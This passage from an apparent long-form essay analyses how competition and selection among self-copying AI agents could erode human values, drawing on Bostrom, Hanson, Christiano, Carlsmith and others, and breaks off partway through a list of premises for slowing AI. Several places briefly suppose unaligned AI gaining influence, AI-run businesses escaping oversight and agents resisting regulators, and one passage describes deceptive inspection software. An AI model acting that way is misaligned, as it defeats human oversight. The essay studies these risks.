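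Current limits on population growth may not last. If technology and society stayed as they are now, evolution would gradually favour people who wanted many children or disliked contraception, and cultural change might have the same effect sooner. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average. Digital minds could remove the limits much faster, because they can copy themselves almost instantly and the copies need no childhood.

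Suppose a population of digital minds doubles every week while the economy doubles every year, far faster than any country has ever grown. After 20 weeks there would be about a million times as many minds but only about 30% more wealth, so average income would have fallen roughly 800,000-fold. In practice the copying would stop long before that, when new copies could no longer pay for the computers they ran on. The economist Thomas Malthus described this condition, in which population grows until most people live close to subsistence. A guaranteed income would not help, since unlimited copying would soon bankrupt whoever paid it.

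Biology does not limit how fast AI agents can be copied, but people still decide how many copies to run. Bostrom's calculation applies to minds that copy themselves freely and live on what they earn, so its relevance to AI depends on whether people ever let agents do that or fail to stop them.

### Dying out or holding a smaller share

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic agents" for beings that stay conscious and keep doing the things that make life good. He describes two ways they could lose. More efficient rivals might gradually take their resources until they died out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. The careful agents in the 48-round example lost in the second way, because they kept multiplying while their share shrank.

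Whether a shrinking share of the economy is a tragedy depends partly on how much the economy grows. If eudaemonic agents go from owning everything to owning a tenth, but the economy grows twentyfold, they end up with twice as much as before. Bostrom allows for this and notes that robots without feelings could make the conscious population richer. He still thinks that surviving with a small share would be a disaster if the rivals had used up resources, including unclaimed matter in space, that could have supported good lives. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist has less reason to agree if those people are safe and prosperous. Bostrom concludes that, if competition does lead to this outcome by default, only a singleton could reliably prevent it.

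### Value erosion

An evolutionary future need not be bad. Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the bad kind "value erosion" in *AI Governance* (2020). He starts from the familiar worry that developers in a race will cut corners on safety, and generalises it. Whenever something people value reduces performance in a high-stakes contest, competitors are under pressure to give it up. In the long run, the companies, countries or AIs that spread may be ones with bad values that nobody can dislodge.

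Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, adds the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who prepared to tell Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The same argument can be made against almost any restraint on a national champion, whatever the restraint's merits. But it requires a real trade-off between restraint and competitiveness, and there is none where customers insist on safety, as Boudry says airline passengers do.

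Assadi connects value erosion to existential risk, which Bostrom defined as the danger of an outcome that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. An evolutionary future would amount to value erosion if it curtailed that potential in this way, even if life in it were quite pleasant. Assadi argues that this is plausible because the best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one, and the traits that win competitions are unlikely to match perfectly the traits that make a future good. A future that people chose could also fail this demanding standard, for example if governments agreed on a comfortable but unambitious world and so lost most of what was possible. The argument therefore favours choosing over competing only if people would choose a better future than selection would produce, and Assadi leaves open how good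 or bad an unchosen future would be.

### Doubts about the long run

Competition might preserve much of what people care about. Dancing, poetry and expensive parties were common among our ancestors despite having no obvious use, and biologists often explain such behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake. A peacock's tail, for example, shows a peahen that he is fit enough to carry it. Future minds might keep art and play for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts this, though he considers it hard to rule out. Many displays evolved through competition for mates, and copied minds would not need mates. Auditors might certify a mind's abilities directly, much as lenders trust bank statements more than designer suits. Some displays are also merely wasteful, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

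Critics object that centuries of competition have left most people better off. Dafoe replies that people may have gained after the Industrial Revolution because machines made human labour more productive and countries became powerful by having educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces labour more than it assists it, and governments need their citizens' support less, competition would no longer reward treating people well. This is a better reply than pointing to the early farmers, because it identifies what might change. Critics can also check it, since the worry should fade if human work keeps its value as AI improves.

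Modern societies also keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies, although it is generally safer. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without obviously helping anyone compete. If selection were as strong as its theorists suppose, it should have removed more of these practices and institutions by now.

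Assadi has two replies. One is that societies can afford such practices because they are rich and growing richer. If fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth might then push it back to subsistence, leaving people little to spend on anything except survival. This return to subsistence depends on Bostrom's point about reproduction, because a population that stayed small could remain rich without further economic growth.

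The other reply is that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to finish. An institution that suits one level of technology doesn't have time to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. If technological change slowed or stopped, the best competitors at the current level could gradually take over.

The pace of change matters only relative to how fast the competitors reproduce. If a round takes a month, a new technology every two years might well have interrupted the grasping agents in the 48-round example before they caught up. With daily rounds, they would catch up in less than seven weeks. AI may speed up both technological change and the copying of whatever succeeds, so Assadi's reply does not show that selection will stay weak until progress ends.

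AI could also make values easier to keep. Assadi notes that values drift partly because people die and their successors disagree, whereas AI systems need not age, can store complicated values without copying errors, and could go back to an earlier version if their goals changed. These abilities would help preserve values only where something protected the holders of those values from more efficient rivals. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between many powers or a lasting advantage for defence might provide that protection.

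Sceptics can object that nobody can forecast so far ahead, but Bostrom argued in a 2009 paper that the distant future is not always harder to predict. We may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey and yet know where she will be after five. The comparison helps only if we know her destination, and Bostrom himself wrote in 2004 that we have no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads to his dystopias by default. Assadi makes a weaker claim, that expecting competition to settle the future is no more speculative than expecting humanity to choose it, and admits that Malthusian prophets such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich were badly wrong about imminent disaster. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the possibility, but it gives no estimate of how likely an evolutionary future is.

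## Wasteful rivalry and values that lose even without it

Competitors could avoid some, but not all, of the futures that nobody wants by agreeing to avoid them. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of competitive loss. In the first, a negative-sum contest, every competitor ends up worse off than under some available alternative. In the second, agents with good values fall behind because their rivals gain from doing what those values forbid, which can happen even if nobody wastes anything. He thinks people often confuse the two, including Scott Alexander in *Meditations on Moloch*, a well-known essay on ruinous competition.

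The ten grocers who all open on Sundays are in a negative-sum contest, since each would rather close if the others did. Suppose one of them loves opening on Sundays and would do it even at a loss. He has no reason to sign a contract to close. The other nine can open on Sundays too, close and lose customers to him, or find some way to stop him.

### Contests that every party would rather avoid

In an arms race, each country builds weapons because the other does, and both would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for everything else. Economists model such contests with a simple formula. Suppose two powers each hold 50 units of resources and compete for new territory worth 100. Each can spend some of its resources on the race, and each wins a share of the territory in proportion to its spending. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first ends up with:

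50 − a + 100 × a / (a + b)

The first power gains by spending more until its last unit of spending wins one unit of territory, which happens when 100b / (a + b)² = 1. The two powers are alike, so they spend the same amount, and the equation gives 25 each. They then divide the territory equally, as they could have done without spending anything, and finish with 75 each instead of 100. Both would gain from a promise not to race, but it has to be binding, because if one power spent nothing, the other could take all the territory by spending almost nothing.

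*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), applies this kind of reasoning to space colonization. Colonists send out self-copying probes, or seeds, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each colony grows for a while, then launches its own seeds, most of which break down or hit dust on the way. If a colony launches N seeds and one in every A survives the trip, N / A arrive on average.

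If N / A is well above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonies there could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still more than replace themselves. Their descendants would become the new front, and the same reasoning would apply to them. The front stops speeding up only when N / A falls to 1. At that point, if a star's resources are enough for a million seeds, on average 999,999 of them are lost, and the colonists have turned nearly everything they had into speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that leaves charcoal and ash. Colonists who fall behind the front have inherited their ancestors' preferences, so they rush to catch up instead of settling down.

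Hanson wrote the paper mainly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but it has become the standard example of a negative-sum contest on the largest scale. Some values also lose out in the model. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can mutate, so the front comes to consist of those who care most about staying there. An agreement to go slowly would have to keep binding people whose values had changed since their ancestors signed it, and it would be hard to police. In a March 1998 email about the model, Hanson pointed out that the resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead of the agreed pace would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

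The result depends on how far colonists travel in each hop. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so pass through many generations, which gives selection a long time to work. Settlers who launched directly at distant targets would have few generations and would need only limited resources. But that plan was not designed for maximum speed, and competition might push settlers away from it.

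Something similar may be happening between AI companies. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model of two companies that scale up their technology and so raise the risk of a disaster that would permanently reduce both companies' earnings to zero. A stable slowdown depends mainly on some transparency about what each company is developing and on each company's ability to regard the other as trustworthy and rational. In the model, both companies know how the risk rises with the technology, whereas real companies don't, and a company that thinks the risk is tiny may not believe it is in a negative-sum contest.

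### The strategy-stealing assumption

Good values might still lose even if everyone could make binding agreements. That depends on an assumption that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Flexible influence is money, knowledge, power or anything else that its holders can later use for whatever they decide they want.

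*The strategy-stealing assumption* takes its name from an argument in game theory. In some board games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the second player's method. The paper applies this idea to a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry each group should do as well as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the influence. If this is right, the careful agents in the earlier 48-round example could copy whatever gave the grasping agents their 10% advantage, and the grasping share would stay at 1%.

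A standard test case is a competition between a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, and a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that only wants to make paperclips. Both need energy, computers, factories and defences, so the utilitarian can do everything the paperclip maximiser does until the very end, when one builds happy minds and the other builds paperclips. In a wasteful race, both would rather stop, since each wants the resources for something else. The utilitarian has no inherent disadvantage here, and the assumption holds.

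An agent with power-maximising values prizes growth and resources for their own sake, and has no later use to save them for. Carlsmith calls such agents locust-like, though he came to regret the label because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose one of the two powers in the contest for territory cares only about winning new territory, and treats what it already holds as a means to that. It spends all 50 units. The other power's best reply is to spend about 21, which wins it 29% of the territory and leaves it with about 59 units altogether, compared with 75 against an ordinary rival. If it also spent all 50, it would finish with only 50.

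Carlsmith argues that nobody can negotiate their way out of this, just as nobody can persuade a leopard to cooperate. The example suggests that this is only partly right. The growth-seeking power would win about 71 units of territory by racing, so it should accept a treaty that gave it slightly more than that without a race. The other power would then keep its original 50 units and get nearly 29 of the new ones, which is much better than it would do in the race but far below the 100 it would get from a fair treaty with an ordinary rival. It gets less because a rival that is willing to burn everything can demand better terms. Carlsmith's claim fits an agent that enjoys the burning itself, or that loves building weapons, since no treaty can offer it a substitute.

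### Where copying a rival fails

Power-maximising agents are the extreme case, but Carlsmith lists more ordinary reasons why decent agents might be unable or unwilling to copy a rival's strategy.

Moral constraints are the most obvious reason that some values can lose even without wasteful rivalry. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that consists of lying and stealing. Even an agent without absolute rules may find that the winning strategy involves so much suffering or tyranny that using it would defeat the purpose of winning. People sometimes answer that free societies have outperformed dictatorships, but Carlsmith thinks that a century or so of evidence tells us little about all possible political systems.

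The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop that competition produces many of these constraints. A group whose members help one another and punish cheats will usually beat a collection of loners, which may be why people evolved friendship and a sense of fairness. Millidge expects AI agents to be under similar pressure if they have roughly equal power, deal with one another repeatedly and remember who cheated. He admits that AI agents might not meet these conditions, for example if some became far stronger than the rest or clever enough to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them. One commenter on the talk objected, much as Hendrycks did in 2023, that the cooperation might leave humans out. The commenter wrote that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

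An agent that cares about humans is also at a disadvantage because it has to keep fragile bodies alive, with breathable air and moderate temperatures, and its rivals don't. Suppose competing industries grow until their waste heat starts to warm the oceans. An agent that wants to protect people must slow its own growth or build enormous shelters, while an indifferent rival can keep growing. This burden would be trivial for a rich civilisation under little pressure, but it could be decisive in an all-out race.

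Agents also differ in how much they care about value drift, meaning gradual change in their own goals or their successors' goals. A careful agent tests each new version of itself before giving it any power. A rival that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the tests and try bolder designs. Suppose testing lowers growth by 2 percentage points per round. The careless population then doubles relative to the careful one about every 35 rounds, even if the careful agents copy everything else their rivals do.

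Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion than others. If frightening or flattering messages win converts faster than accurate ones, a movement that insists on accuracy will grow more slowly, and it can't copy its rivals' methods without giving up that commitment. Carlsmith leaves open whether persuasion would favour good values or bad ones.

Incaution can be an advantage even when it is a mistake. An agent that never asks whether its plan causes suffering acts sooner than one that stops to think, even though the faster agent might have rejected the plan on reflection. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a race to launch the first space probes, in which anyone who took time to think about where the probes should go and what they should do there would be at a disadvantage.

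The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related problem in an exchange with Christiano. An aligned AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, so it may lose to an unaligned AI that pursues its own goals as skillfully as it can. Christiano replied that users would not give detailed orders such as starting a car company. They would tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and leave the methods to it. This would avoid bad business plans, but it wouldn't help when users want the wrong things. Christiano worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, or would care less about the distant future than their rivals did. He thought that caring less about the future would give unaligned AI only a one-time advantage. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage might destroy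 much of the future's potential value.

Some of these handicaps have little to do with goodness. A cautious paperclip maximiser would also have to test its successors, and a wicked agent might have rules of its own. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little unfair to search every imaginable set of values for one that beats yours, since there will nearly always be one. The more important question is which rivals people will actually build and which of those will last long enough to grow.

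### Competing now and spending later

An optimist can reply that the disadvantage may be real but too small to matter. The researcher Carl Shulman makes this case by imagining two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. One wants to fill the stars with happy people and the other only wants to expand. The first can expand just as fast as the second and start creating happy people once there is no space left to colonise.

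The happier civilisation's probes need extra instructions so that they remember their purpose. A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a library of technology, so the instructions might add a billionth to the data on board and reduce its speed by perhaps a trillionth. After its rival had travelled 10 billion light-years, the happier civilisation would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Luck would matter far more, since a single collision with a meteorite could delay a probe by longer. The universe is also expanding, which puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race is too short for such a handicap to add up. Copying errors shouldn't erase the instructions either, since a computer can compare spare copies.

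The patient civilisation would waste resources along with its rivals for as long as doing so helped it gain territory. It would stop near the end, when burning a star could no longer help it reach another. This would take enormous self-control, though patience may be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person.

Shulman's argument is strong for a race to claim empty space but weaker if the winners then fight over what they claimed. A patient agent can keep its share if defence takes fewer resources than attack. Otherwise it must keep arming against neighbours who may enjoy arming, and it never gets to use its resources for what it values. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence will have the advantage at about 80%, and so expects power-maximisers to destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value if nobody restrains them. These are guesses about physics and engineering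 that nobody can test yet.

A 2022 essay criticizes a different part of the plan. Much writing on AI assumes that values and competition will soon "decouple", because AI systems will be able to pass on their goals perfectly, and whatever values are dominant at that moment will then shape everything that follows. The essay gives at least a 30% chance that this is wrong and that competition will continue to shape values indefinitely. Over the long run, an agent has to design many generations of successors, some with completely new kinds of minds. An agent that accepts any powerful successor can take more risks than one that insists on successors that share its values. History has some parallels, since countries whose colonies broke away have often had more influence on the world than countries that kept tight control.

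Selection also works against too little faithfulness, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it soon has no descendants that share its character. The essay concludes that selection would favour some middle level of faithfulness, probably highest in settled places and lowest near new territory or new ideas, where recklessness gains the most. If so, the patient plan fails, because the civilisation that meant to spend its winnings on happiness would have lost that aim by then. A fanatical paperclip maximiser would also drift away from its goal. The essay therefore treats the AI systems that come after us as something like an alien species, and guesses that their future would be about a tenth as good as one that humans controlled. It recommends delaying advanced AI to allow time to design successors whose flourishing people would welcome.

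The two sides disagree mainly about how much growth a population gives up by preserving its goals. Copying a goal exactly takes a computer almost no resources. Checking that a redesigned and far more capable mind will still act on the goal is much harder, and Shulman's probes avoid this problem only if they never need redesigning. If the careful population falls behind by 2% a round, the careless one doubles relative to it every 35 rounds. At one part in a trillion, the doubling would take about 700 billion rounds. Nobody knows where the real figure lies between these two, but it should be highest during a long period of rapid redesign, like the one AI is now going through.

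### How bad the winners would be

Carlsmith thinks it may be too bleak to picture a world of power-maximisers as a mass of identical machines. The power-maximisers would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so they would probably be extremely intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Competition might also keep producing new strategies and new kinds of agents, as it does in nature, instead of settling on a single best design. Millidge gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean and still come in many varieties.

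Carlsmith doesn't find this very reassuring. Such a world might include curiosity and some forms of cooperation, but there is less reason to expect joy or any concern for the weak, and it might also contain a great deal of suffering. He thinks unrestrained competition is likely enough to end very badly that we shouldn't allow it.

### What agreements can and cannot cure

The remedy for a negative-sum contest is a binding agreement. None of the parties wants the waste, so they need only a way to check on one another and a penalty large enough to deter cheating. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these contests, partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

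An agreement among willing parties doesn't stop an agent that gains from breaking it and doesn't mind the waste. The others must prevent such agents from coming into existence or keep them too weak to matter. Carlsmith says this could mean forbidding anyone to create AI systems with power-maximising values, or limiting how fast any party can reproduce, arm itself or settle space. He calls these measures scary because whoever had the power to enforce them could misuse it.

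They would also be difficult to write. A patient altruist and a power-maximiser behave the same way while the competition lasts, so an inspector who saw only their conduct could not tell them apart. Power-maximising values may develop gradually. A company may begin by wanting growth for the sake of its customers and come to want growth itself, and Carlsmith expects competition to reward each step in that direction. A ban on the extreme case would miss most of these steps.

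If a developer or government that refuses to slow down frontier AI would accept a verified agreement that bound all its rivals too, it is in a negative-sum contest, and better inspection may be enough to persuade it to join a pause. If it would refuse even then, because it expects to win or values speed itself, the others have to offer it better terms, restrain it, or accept that it will gain on them.

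## Three ways to stop selection, and why timing matters

A country facing a rival that will not stop racing can overrule it, join with others to deter it, or become secure enough to ignore it. Assadi turns these options into three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage of defence over attack.

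### World government, coordination and defence

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly wherever people live, including in space. It could therefore ban a practice that helps competitors win but has bad long-run effects. In the freight example, it could require human review of every contract, and no carrier would be outside its jurisdiction.

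The evidence on whether a world government will form is mixed. Human societies have grown from bands of relatives to empires and superpowers, and *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a paper from Stockholm's Institute for Futures Studies, argues that several theories of international relations predict a unified world if humanity avoids extinction. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and today's global bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it finds building a bomb, but it cannot force the country to stop. A world government could also form by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a future acceleration that takes one country from 15% to 95%. Even that might not be enough against nuclear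 weapons. Any world government would then have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have covered only a small fraction of the time that the Earth will remain habitable.

Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at every spot, and they enforced the system themselves. Similarly, states agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

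Military rivals find this harder. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60 to 40 and avoid the war, but the first country would then be stronger and could demand more. Assadi discusses possible remedies, including large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and jointly built machines that enforce the terms. The machines would require each side to trust software that the other helped to write. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write innocent-looking inspection software that would secretly certify fake warheads. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass. Assadi therefore doubts the common view that advanced AIs will cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. If those AIs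 resemble current systems, their code may be about as hard to read as a brain.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a community could live as it liked without fear of conquest. Farmers displaced foragers on the major continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, and some islanders still live as foragers. Distance may protect people again in space, since in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Until then, a defensive advantage may not last. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

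### A lower bound

Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability. The vertical bar means "given that":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the other two)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no lasting world government will form. If none does, they see a 60% chance that coordination also fails, and if both fail, a 50% chance that defence gives no protection. The chance that all three fail is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. An evolutionary future also requires that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance that either happens, the figure falls to 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168, or about 17%.

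Assadi uses the formula to argue that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a specific set of confident beliefs. Sceptics need a little less confidence than that suggests. Someone who is 80% confident of each condition, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is under 1%. But these conditional probabilities are easy to misjudge. States that distrust one another too much to form a world government will probably struggle with treaties as well. If the sceptic is only 50% confident of coordination in such a world, the bound rises to 2%.

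The product is a lower bound because the three conditions make it possible to choose the future but do not guarantee it. A world government might decline to restrain competition or lack the knowledge to foresee where it leads. The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If that is wrong, the product is not a lower bound. If only half of the unrestrained worlds ended up somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen, the 21% would become 10.5%.

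Millidge gives a reason to doubt this assumption in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He credits competition with producing human friendship and fairness, and it might produce them again. That would make the future more attractive, but it would still not be the result of anyone's choice.

### Changing which types get ahead

Bostrom had already reached a stricter conclusion in 2004, that only a singleton could steer evolution. He considered two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who keep doing what makes life good.

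One way to stop selection is to prevent their rivals from ever appearing. Error-correcting codes could make digital copies exact, but minds also change when they learn, acquire new abilities or join with other minds, and a society that prevented all such change would stagnate. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, so rivals already exist. Bostrom thinks prevention can help only in particular cases, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

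Bostrom's preferred method is to change the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and the number of successors it leaves. Laws and customs already affect that relation. He rejects the complaint that changing it would prop up the weak, because how a society is set up partly determines who counts as strong.

In the 48-round example, careful agents multiply by 1.5 each round and grasping ones by 1.65. Since 1.5 / 1.65 is about 0.91, a tax that cuts the grasping type's growth factor by about 9% would make the two types grow equally fast and keep their shares constant. A heavier tax would shrink the grasping share, and a lighter one would only slow its rise. Raising the careful agents' growth factor by 10% would work as well as the 9% tax.

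Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because some of the work he wants to discourage is very productive. Under a tax, people would still use the more efficient agents where they brought the greatest returns. He doesn't want to eliminate every other kind of agent, since many would be harmless or useful. The method requires tax collectors who can tell the types apart, since a grasping agent that passes for a careful one would avoid the tax. It also requires a decent estimate of the grasping type's advantage.

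Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that markets would preserve music and leisure without subsidies, even if people value them. More productive agents might take property by force, or influence governments to pass laws that favour them. The original population's values might drift. And the survival of eudaemonic life in the distant future is a public good, so a million people could all want it while each leaves the others to pay for it.

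### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton will do

One country can tax its own grasping agents, but the tax slows its growth. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one taxes grasping agents out of existence while the other lets them take over. The first then grows by a factor of 1.5 each round and the second by 1.65. After 24 rounds the second country is almost ten times as large, and the first country's share of the combined total has fallen from half to about 9%. The tax has eliminated grasping agents within the first country, but selection now acts between countries and favours the one without the tax. A singleton has no rivals, so selection cannot act against it at a higher level.

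Bostrom also considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive a general war without a singleton. Alliances in such a war would probably include both eudaemonic agents and other types, and agents able to make permanently binding commitments might negotiate a place in the winning alliance. Some eudaemonic agents would then be permanently safe. But a permanent alliance with no outside rivals is itself a singleton, so these agents would still end up in one, after a ruinous war.

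His conclusion is closer to Assadi's than it looks, because a singleton need not be a government. Bostrom's list of possible forms includes a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful and benevolent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a self-enforcing moral code. *What is a Singleton?* explains how such a code might spread without a central authority. People who follow the code treat other followers better than outsiders, so once enough people have joined, it is in everyone else's interest to join too. Strong coordination in Assadi's sense would therefore often amount to a singleton in Bostrom's.

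The main difference between the two is defence. If attacks could not succeed, the careful country's share of the total could fall to 9% and it could still live as it pleased. It would lose most of the unclaimed resources to its faster neighbour, which Bostrom regards as a disaster in itself. Someone who mainly wants a safe home for a good way of life could accept that outcome, and for that person Bostrom's "only" is too strong.

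A singleton would also face competition within itself, between ministries, companies, ideas and the AI systems that carry out its orders. Carlsmith asks whether it would have to stop selection at all these levels, and what that would mean. A commenter on one essay about steering the long-run future went further, claiming that lasting control would mean controlling all competition, along every dimension, forever, and adding that learning may itself depend on trying variants and keeping whatever works. Bostrom answers that a singleton can tolerate a great deal of experiment, since it keeps the power to step in later if a development threatens its basic laws. To do so, it would have to notice the threat in time.

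These arguments don't settle what to do this year. Bostrom ends his 2004 paper by warning that even if a singleton is the only way to avoid disaster, which policies make sense now is a separate question. Creating a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of permanent worldwide oppression.

### From the long run to the present

An argument about thousands of years supports a policy for 2026 only if waiting would do harm. People who make the argument often assume that competition can be restrained only for a limited time. Four considerations of unequal strength support this assumption: the speed of copying, the way competitors prepare for the future, the growing influence of whoever is winning, and the permanence of some decisions.

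Bostrom notes that the "long run" may be quite short for minds that reproduce quickly. But if rounds were daily, even the careful agents would multiply about 280 million times in 48 rounds, and nobody could supply the chips for that in seven weeks. A chip shortage limits the total number of agents but doesn't protect the careful ones, because owners can still move their chips from one type to the other. The speed of selection therefore depends on how often owners switch. If they reconsider every three months, when a new model comes out, 48 rounds take 12 years, which is short for constitutional change but long enough to pass a tax. Fast copying is a reason to hurry only if owners also reallocate chips quickly or let the agents do it.

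Bostrom argues that powers which expect to be outcompeted may give up their less productive activities in advance, so the effects of selection could appear before selection itself. A freight company, for example, might dismiss its reviewers because it expects a rival to do so. This is plausible, and it would make the process look sudden, but anticipation can also help. Parties that foresee a ruinous contest have a reason to sign an agreement before it starts, as governments did when they limited CFCs.

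There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave under threat of replacement. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026), participants played repeated Tullock contests, which work much like the race for territory between two powers with 50 units each. Earlier experiments had found that people in these contests spend more than a profit-seeker would. When the experimenters replaced participants according to their performance, competition became less intense, so the threat of elimination does not always make people compete harder. The result is less reassuring about the freight company. Selection removes overspending because it hurts the player who does it, and by the same logic it would remove a human reviewer whose salary brings in no customers.

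Waiting also makes a tax politically harder to impose. When grasping agents are 1% of the population, their owners can do little to stop one. After 48 rounds, when they are half of it, their owners have far more money to spend on lawyers, campaigns and lobbyists, and the agents themselves may control things that governments need. MacAskill describes how a small advantage of this kind can become permanent. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. An industry that can block regulation for a few years could use that time to block it for longer in the same way.

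Governments restricted CFCs while companies were making and selling them, and legislators abolished slavery even though slaveholders had an enormous stake in it. In the United States, though, abolition took a civil war. Vested interests make later restraint harder, sometimes much harder, but they have not made it impossible. An AI industry might be different if its agents could resist regulators directly.

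The most dramatic claim is that some choices cannot be undone. MacAskill thinks a dominant power could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way. Rulers who never aged could stay in office, and designers could give new minds whatever loyalties they liked. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the reachable galaxies beyond it, so space could be settled soon after AI takes off. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first might keep them indefinitely.

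Most of these mechanisms would stop selection, however. If an unchanging AI enforced an unchanging constitution, the fittest values could not keep taking over. The mechanisms are good reasons to care about who holds power when AI becomes strong enough to lock things in. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue on similar grounds that people can influence the very long run by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. The mechanisms are weaker reasons to fear endless competition. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, observes that competition between societies might itself prevent lock-in. Anyone who argues both that the future will soon be locked in and that selection will keep reshaping it has to explain which parts will be locked in. The race for space is one case where the two fears are compatible,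 because a scramble won by the fastest settlers could produce a division of the stars that nobody chose and nobody can reverse.

The most direct reply to the closing-window premise is that people can impose restraint later, when they have better tools. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas consider this in *The Choice Transition*, an essay about the point at which deliberate steering becomes the main force shaping history. They think AI could help people steer by improving foresight, negotiating on behalf of many parties at once, and inspecting secret facilities without leaking what it finds. But they also think competition between AI-run companies could prevent steering. A company today can honour its owners' values partly because its rivals employ people with consciences and cannot expand at will, and AI-run rivals might have neither limitation. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think this would perhaps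 not prevent steering forever, because the businesses would still work for people, who could eventually make agreements with one another. The exception is if too many of the businesses escape oversight or actively work against it.

Assadi raises a different problem with waiting, which is that competition can change what people want. If they later get the chance to stop it, they will choose with values it has already altered. In the 48-round example, suppose that agents or their owners vote on a tax and that each type votes for its own interests. The tax passes easily at the start, when 99% are careful, and fails after 72 rounds, when 91% are grasping. The voters in round 72 are not coerced and may be quite content, but by the standards of the people who started, the delay has led to a worse decision.

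Whether waiting is safe therefore depends less on the date than on whether people can still intervene later. They usually can under ordinary commercial competition. A legislature that regrets letting freight companies drop their reviewers can require reviewers again the next year, at some cost. But nobody can recall the copies of a self-copying agent once someone publishes its weights, or probes launched at nearly the speed of light.

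## The case for slowing down until institutions are ready

If people can restrain competition among AI agents more easily now than later, those who fear it have a reason to slow AI down while they prepare. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI agents will multiply and compete, and the competition will reward agents and owners that give up things people value.
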